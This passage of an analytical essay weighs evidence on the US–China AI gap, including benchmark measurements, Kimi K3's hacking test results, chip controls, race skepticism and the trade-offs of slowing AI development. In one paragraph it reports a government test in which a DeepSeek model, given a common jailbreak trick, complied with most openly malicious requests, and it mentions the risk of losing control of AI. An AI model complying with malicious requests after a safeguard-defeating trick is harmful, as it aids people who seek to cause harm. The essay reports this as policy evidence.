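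In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese rivals are closing the gap by doing this without permission. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with those firms and was asking for tighter export controls. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China likewise wrote that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

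A score is still valid if the model learned through distillation, but distillation affects what the score implies about next year. If a Chinese company is only a few months behind because it can copy American models, the gap should widen when American companies block the copying. A country that depends on copying would find it hard to take the lead. Copied skills may also be uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a reason why a later Moonshot model did much worse on hacking tests than on general ones. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it.

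The gap is far longer when measured by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. By this measure, Qwen3-Max was more than two and a half years behind in December 2025, rather than eight months. The estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, is 33 times the estimate for Qwen3-Max. Epoch labels several of these figures speculative, but even a large error would not close a 33-fold gap.

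Chinese companies got much more out of each operation than OpenAI had in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored 19 points higher on Epoch's index. Compute still limits how many people can use a model and how many experiments a company can run, which test scores don't measure.

### The 2026 measurements

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely," but warned of growing questions about the reliability of benchmarks. The Next Web (2026) reported the underlying figure as 2.7 percent, compared with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major tests in May 2023.

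The two figures measure different things. The 2023 gaps are differences in the share of questions that models got right. The 2.7 percent seems to come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of 1,464. But the zero on this scale is arbitrary, so the percentage means little. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut it to 1.6 percent with the same votes. If Arena's ratings follow the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a small lead, but it measures which answers people like rather than whether a model can do a hard task.

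Other percentage estimates are also hard to compare. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's research arm put the gap at a record low of 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Yet Stanford's figure in March, during that period, was 2.7 percent. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent, also "the lowest on record." China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure is close to Stanford's.

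Gaps in months are easier to compare, and most of them shrank over the year.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months (4 in hacking) |

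GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, the company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on December 11, 2025, six months and five days earlier. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Epoch estimates a gap of four months and CAISI a gap of eight, for nearly the same period. Epoch compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, but this probably explains little of the difference, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The mix of tests probably matters more, since Chinese models do worst on CAISI's private tests. Epoch also averages over every day since January, while CAISI evaluated one model at one time.

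Epoch AI's figures show that a short lag in months can coincide with a large gap in points. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points. Epoch calculates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points is about seven months. A four-month lag with an 8-point gap suggests that American models were improving faster than the trend, since a faster leader opens the same gap in fewer months.

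### Kimi K3 and after

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and assessments of the US-China gap followed within days. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI," according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. On one general index K3 trailed only the two newest American models. The newsletter Interconnects gave a more cautious estimate, that the gap had shrunk from six to nine months, a figure that was itself debated, to perhaps three to five.

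A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a reason to doubt the strongest verdicts. The British and American testing institutes asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 still beat GLM-5.2, which reached step 11, and K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten tries.

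The institutes call the results preliminary, and K3's overall hacking rating depends on the Chrome test alone. They switched off the safeguards on the American models, so the comparison shows what those models can do without the restrictions ordinary customers face. The results still contradict the claim that Chinese models have "caught up" in hacking, one of the abilities that worries governments most. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), contrasted the test with Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models, but agreed that it was probably the strongest Chinese model.

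By autumn some commentators had changed their view. In September Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. On November 27 the same site published Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which put the possible lag at up to nine months and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Both could be right, because the September figure estimates the gap at the time and the November figure is a projection of what it may become. The projection has no date, so it is unclear when to check it.

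### What people said in 2021

Some well-known warnings from 2021 are old enough to judge in part. In March, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, warned that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change. In December, the commission's chair, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published a Wall Street Journal article headlined "China Will Soon Lead the U.S. in Tech."

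The commission's warning covers the decade ending in 2031. More than halfway through, it has not come true for AI models, since Epoch finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. A defender could point out that the warning depended on trends continuing, which the commission was trying to prevent. Trends did change, as Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and American companies invested heavily in AI after ChatGPT appeared that November.

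Allison and Schmidt's "soon" has no date, and their "tech" covers much more than AI. Their claim looks stronger across that wider field. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compared China with the G7 countries and their partners on eight layers of the technology that AI depends on. They found China dominant in raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners were dominant in chips, cloud computing and applications and slightly ahead in networks. They rated the two sides even on AI models, which is more favorable to China than any of the CAISI tests supports.

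The boldest claim came from Nicolas Chaillan, who told the Financial Times in October 2021, just after resigning as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, that America would have no chance against China in fifteen to twenty years and that in his opinion the contest was already over. The forecast can't be checked until 2036 to 2041. His claim that the contest was already over looks wrong, at least for AI models. But he was also talking about cyberwarfare and the Pentagon's slow adoption of software, and test scores for AI models have little to do with either.

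### Chip controls and DeepSeek

When Washington restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, some people expected the controls to cripple Chinese AI and others expected them to push China into making its own chips. Few gave a number or a date, and neither forecast has fully come true so far. Epoch found that Chinese models lagged by 14 months in the spring of 2024 and by less in every later period it measured, so the controls did not cripple Chinese AI. But the House Select Committee on the CCP concludes that China still cannot make the most advanced AI chips at the scale or quality it needs, and that this leaves it with weaker models and reliant on foreign cloud services.

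Whether the controls "worked" depends on how large the gap would have been without them, which nobody can observe. Supporters can cite the large difference in training compute, which the controls were meant to produce, and critics can cite the small difference in scores, which they predicted. The question is still debated in Washington, where Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on December 2, describes a choice between strict enforcement and bargaining with Beijing.

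DeepSeek's release of R1 on January 20, 2025, was the first big test of claims that China had caught up. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment." R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 and o1 from December. That puts it one to four months behind, and Epoch's published minimum gap of four months matches the upper end of that range. According to The Next Web, R1 briefly matched the best American model that February.

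Those who said in January 2025 that China had nearly caught up were therefore close to right about that month, but wrong if they expected the gap to keep closing, because by December it was about eight months. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones. Two months later, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. Thorbecke observed in *DeepSeek's V4 Model Shows Widening Gap with US Frontier AI* that markets barely reacted when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Compared with the scores, the reactions to R1 and V4 suggest that commentators respond more to how much a release surprises them than to the size of the gap.

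### Stated leads in 2025

In 2025, several people estimated the US lead in months, and Epoch's scores make it possible to check those estimates against the best Chinese model at the time.

| Speaker | Date | Stated lag | Lag on Epoch's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee, head of the Chinese startup 01.AI | March 2025 | about 3 months in some core technologies | 3 to 6 months |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | June 2025 | 3 to 6 months | about 6 months |
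| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | November 2025 | "nanoseconds" | about 7 months |

The actual gap falls just within Sacks's range. DeepSeek had updated R1 in late May, and o1 had reached the updated model's level almost six months before Sacks spoke. Lee's figure is at the short end, though he limited it to some technologies and thought China was ahead in others. Huang was not offering a measurement. The same day, he had told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race," without saying when, and he then softened the claim.

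Each stated gap was equal to or smaller than the measured one. Three statements are weak evidence, and each speaker had a reason to prefer a small gap. Lee ran a Chinese AI company, Huang wanted to sell chips to China, and Sacks was arguing that Washington should worry less about exporting them. A small gap can also support the opposite policy. When Anthropic warned in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were closing in, it was asking for tighter controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a longer lag in January 2025, when he wrote that DeepSeek's V3, the model that R1 was built on, was close to American models seven to ten months older.

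### Official statements in 2026

American official bodies mostly describe what China wants and how it competes, and seldom say how far behind it is. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is the latest from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), also the source of the study of four surprise weapons. It has one chapter on China's use of data and another on what it calls China's bid to control AI technology "from wafer to weights." Calling this a "bid" is a claim about China's intentions, which model test scores cannot confirm or refute. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report makes 30 recommendations, with AI, chips and data security prominent among them.

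*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by the commission's staff, explains why scores may miss part of the competition. It argues that Chinese companies attract users by giving their models away and charging little for using them, and that these users' work improves the models, which attracts still more users. By then, developers had made over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. A country could lead on this count while staying several months behind at the frontier. Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task, and care more about putting AI to use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) also says Chinese developers are competing along other lines, partly because they lack chips. If that is right, who is winning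 depends on which race is being measured.

A November report by the two House committees cites procurement records in which the PLA sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The PLA has also looked at using Chinese models to practise cyberattacks, write software on closed networks and draft medical records. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August, though the report does not disclose what they discussed.

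Procurement records are better evidence of what the PLA wants to try than of what it uses. In a 2026 study, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), CNAS put Chinese AI three to twelve months behind American AI, a range wide enough to include almost every measurement from that year. CNAS judged that China's leading models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that the PLA had not deployed them widely because they need too much power and respond too slowly. On that account, the limit on China's military AI in 2026 was fitting the models to military equipment, and a gap in test scores is weak evidence of how long that will take.

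## How far the military record applies to AI race claims

The argument from the military record to AI has four steps:

1. American assessments of China's forces were wrong by amounts that scorers can measure.
2. Those errors had identifiable causes.
3. The same causes affect claims about the AI race.
4. Readers should therefore discount AI race claims by a similar amount.

Analysts can measure errors in warhead projections and in arrival dates for new weapons, but not in verdicts about who would win a war. Those verdicts are the closest military equivalent of saying that America or China is winning in AI. The measured errors also don't support a routine discount on AI claims, because US analysts overestimated China's warheads for decades and have mostly underestimated them since. At most, the record justifies a wider range around an AI claim, without showing whether to adjust the estimate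 up or down.

Analysts have usually identified the causes of errors in hindsight, which makes those causes less useful for correcting the next claim. By 2019 Kristensen knew why the old warhead forecasts had been too high, which led him to doubt a forecast that turned out to be too low. If the same causes affect AI claims, readers should expect errors but can't infer their size.

### Causes that affect both

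Secrecy hides the strongest military and AI systems. Outsiders can't test unreleased American models, and Chinese models may become harder to examine. According to Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028*, Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models proprietary. Missiles have also been hard to count. Analysts once credited the Soviet Union with dozens of times more intercontinental missiles than it had. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) therefore overstate the contrast when they write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles."

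Some claims about China's AI effort have also come from people who stood to gain from them, just as the highest estimates in the missile gap came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch." Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had Pentagon contracts, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

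Some of these interests conflict. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls "misguided," while Anthropic wants tighter ones, and both say their policy would help America win. A speaker's stake is therefore a reason to look for a second source, but it doesn't show how to correct the number. Transformer has a stake too, because its main funder also paid for research groups that seem to have shaped President Biden's chip policy. Liu discloses this, and the article criticizes the thinking behind that policy, so the funding probably didn't soften it.

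Forecasters of AI also extend trends and trust announced plans. Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans in which Huawei makes 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That may be right, but Gill and O'Hanlon made a similar forecast from the Pentagon's plans for stealth fighters, and the Pentagon then bought far fewer than planned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a projection of China's lag based on earlier years could miss the change, as the Pentagon's 2020 projection of China's warheads did.

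Some AI claims are as hard to check as a judgment about who would win a war over Taiwan. President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" gives no date and doesn't define winning. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticized his administration's 2025 action plan for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor." Anthropic, which believes the competition is real, also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. David Sacks defined winning as the world running on American technology, which can be measured. Under that definition, market share matters more than how many months one country trails the other.

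### Why AI claims are easier to check

China's newest fighters have been flying for two years, and outsiders still can't say how good they are. By contrast, British and American government testers published results within about a week of Moonshot releasing Kimi K3, so Moonshot could not exaggerate the model's abilities for long. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and repeat the tests, but nobody outside the US government can check the Pentagon's evidence for loaded missile silos.

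AI claims can also be checked sooner. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1999 warhead projection took 21 years to check, but a claim that China will catch up within a year takes only one. In a few years, there could be more AI forecasts with specific dates to score than the whole military record supplies, and they would be a much better guide to the next AI forecast. But AI estimates also go out of date quickly. Bloomberg's research arm put the performance gap at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

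Companies, not armed forces, build the leading AI models. The PLA hid the Yuan submarine until photographs appeared online, but a company that wants customers has to show them its product and has a reason to present flattering scores. An undetected Chinese commercial model is therefore less of a concern than an overrated one. This applies less to anything the PLA builds for itself, which outsiders can't download.

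### Widening one claim

In its May paper, Anthropic wrote that the best American systems were thought to be "at least several months ahead" of China's, and called such estimates "necessarily uncertain." A reader can turn this estimate into a range using measurements from about the same date.

Epoch AI estimated an average Chinese lag of four months for early 2026, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, so four to eight months is a reasonable starting range. DeepSeek's own published results deserve less weight, but they implied a lag of only two months, which can set the low end. The high end should allow for unreleased American models, which one forum commenter guessed would add about four months.

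| Allowance | Range for May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI and CAISI measurements | 4 to 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own test results | 2 to 8 months |
| Unreleased American models | 2 to 12 months |

"Several months" is consistent with this, but the range is wide enough to support very different policies. The range was also out of date by July, when one newsletter put the gap at three to five months because of Kimi K3.

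None of the numbers in the table comes from the military record. The military ratio errors can't be applied to the AI claim, because they come from forecasts of how many weapons China would have years later, and the AI claim concerns a lag in time today. Applying them would also give an implausibly wide range. In the nuclear forecasts, the projected number ranged from about 0.3 to 8 times the later figure. For a stated lag of eight months, that spread would give a true lag of anything from one month to more than two years, but Epoch has measured no lag above 14 months since 2023. The procedure is still useful for AI claims, and it consists of asking what kind of claim it is, who measured it and what they couldn't see.

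Anthropic's paper also forecasts that if the United States and its allies stop Chinese companies from evading chip controls and copying American models, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead." That would be 1.7 to 3.4 times the average gap that Epoch measured through 2025. The lag of up to nine months that Ahmed thought possible in November is also below Anthropic's range. To make the forecast checkable, Anthropic would have to state beforehand which policies satisfy the condition and which test measures the lead. Otherwise, a defender could explain a smaller gap in 2028 by saying that Washington had not done enough.

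### Whether there is a race

A separate literature examines whether the United States and China are racing at all. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of race talk from the risks of an actual race, such as developers cutting corners. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announced goal of leading the world in AI.

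*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022), by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, describes two precedents in which American experts raced a rival that wasn't racing. One was the missile gap, and the other was the atomic bomb, which many scientists helped build because they feared a German one. Hitler had decided against a full effort in June 1942, after advisers told him a bomb would take three to four years. Belfield and Ruhl think software makes such mistakes more likely, because a country can fake progress in AI and lead others to chase abilities it never had.

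Both of their cases are false races, so they can't show how often such fears are justified. In the Chinese warhead record, the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2019 warning that the stockpile would at least double came true early.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 essay, arguing that the story of a US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent, and that the race to build it is between American companies. Liu adds that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and that the five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards it.

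People who think the race is real have evidence too. Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded companies trying to build frontier AI. Liu acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a race is under way, but report that Altman and Amodei both think a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first.

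Much of this disagreement is about who counts as a competitor. The skeptics are probably right about the Chinese government's published plans, but Chinese companies can stay within months of the frontier without a government project. Beijing's aims matter more for forecasting, because a government that wanted AGI above all would probably pool its scarce chips, and Liu finds no sign of that.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s failed because its analysts assumed that Chinese leaders wanted what seemed sensible to Americans. This supports the skeptics, who accuse Washington of projecting its own ambitions onto Beijing. But China's leaders later changed their minds about nuclear weapons, and outsiders noticed only after China had begun building silos. The finding that China isn't racing in AI could become outdated in the same way. The Wire China article says only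 that China is not "presently" racing, and much of its evidence is from 2025 or earlier.

The skeptics' works are not independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote the 2018 paper, the 2025 essay, the Wire China article and the study on which Liu based the Transformer article. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, is a separate review of academic and policy writing that also finds numerous ways to challenge the cold-war comparison.

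Claims of an AI race can also help cause one. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, a collection of essays from Cambridge University warns that the race framing can become self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate. If Washington races because it believes Beijing is racing, Beijing may race in response, and a claim that was false when it was made would then appear to have been correct.

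### What each error costs

Some people accept that claims about China may be exaggerated but think it is safer to overestimate a rival. Overestimating China wastes money, but underestimating it could mean the United States loses its lead to a government that, Anthropic warns, could use AI for repression on an unprecedented scale.

Belfield and Ruhl show that past overestimates did harm beyond the money spent. The atomic bomb project took 0.4 percent of American output in 1944, and it gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal, which sped up the Soviet bomb. The missile sprint hastened the development of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. But Belfield and Ruhl write that the scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. The best argument for erring on the high side is that a decision can be reasonable even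 if the estimate behind it turns out wrong.

With AI, an overestimate could lead to disaster. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing: a rival might win, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control." The Lowy Institute describes a situation in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more. An exaggerated report about either side then pushes both to hurry.

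Whether American AI companies should hurry depends on the size of the harms as well as the odds. Let *p* be the probability that China is close enough to take the lead if they slow down, *L* the harm if it does, and *C* the expected harm from the extra accidents that hurrying causes. Hurrying is worthwhile only if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is ten times *C*, *p* must be above 10 percent. If *L* is twice *C*, *p* must be above 50 percent. If *L* and *C* are equal, hurrying is not worthwhile even if China is certain to be close enough.

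Measurements of the gap affect only *p*, so people who agree about the gap can still disagree about what to do. Much of the policy debate concerns *L* and *C*. Anthropic's paper argues that Chinese developers are less careful, which would raise *L*. It cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model, given a common trick for defeating safeguards, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead also reduces the risk of accidents, because the leader can use part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use the time for safety. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because the more decisive the prize looks, the more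 reason the other side has to strike before losing it.

The calculation leaves out that *p* depends partly on what the United States does. If China races because the United States is hurrying, then hurrying raises the chance of the outcome it was meant to prevent.

How much the uncertainty about the gap matters depends on the length of the proposed slowdown. A lead of months can be enough to cover a short delay. Over decades, it may be fair to say, as a Brookings commentary does, that countries only months apart are "for all practical purposes in a dead heat." The table compares several delays with the estimated gap of 2 to 12 months. The first three figures are medians from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

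| Proposal | Delay to AI progress | Against a lead of 2 to 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | far below |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 to 4 weeks | below |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | 2 to 5 months | within |
| Amodei's hoped-for extra time | 1 to 2 years | at the top or above |
| What Lifland thinks safety requires | many years | far above |

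Anthropic has adopted the two shortest delays, and even someone who thinks China is only two months behind has little reason to fear them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. A better measurement of the gap would help most in judging this longer wait, which looks safe if the American lead is a year and risky if it is two months. Comparing the wait with the lead probably overstates the risk, because Chinese companies that learn from American models would slow down too.

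Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. He puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good, so an American company that fell behind could catch up. If China spent half its compute on research and one American company matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much compute as China left for other uses.

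The measurements of the past three years are a reason for caution about this, because American companies have had far more compute throughout and their lead has still been only months. Parrack also concedes that theft or copying could erase the lead overnight, and he wants companies to use the time gained by slowing down to improve their security. His case for modest rules is stronger. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules under discussion would cost 1 to 2 percent, which would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8. Safety failures also cause delays. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

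Leavy (2026) makes the opposing case in its title, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and the worry is reasonable for a slowdown of a year or more without Chinese participation. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, and that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead. A year or two is longer than nearly every measured gap between the two countries, so his plan seems to need either the wider lead that Anthropic's conditional forecast describes or an agreement with Beijing. His essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry rejected the plan, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

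Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, because safety requires years of delay, far longer than any American lead. He would have the United States pause first to show China it was serious, then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. That plan depends heavily on whether Beijing wants to race, which can't be learned by testing Chinese models, and hardly at all on whether the American lead is two months or twelve.
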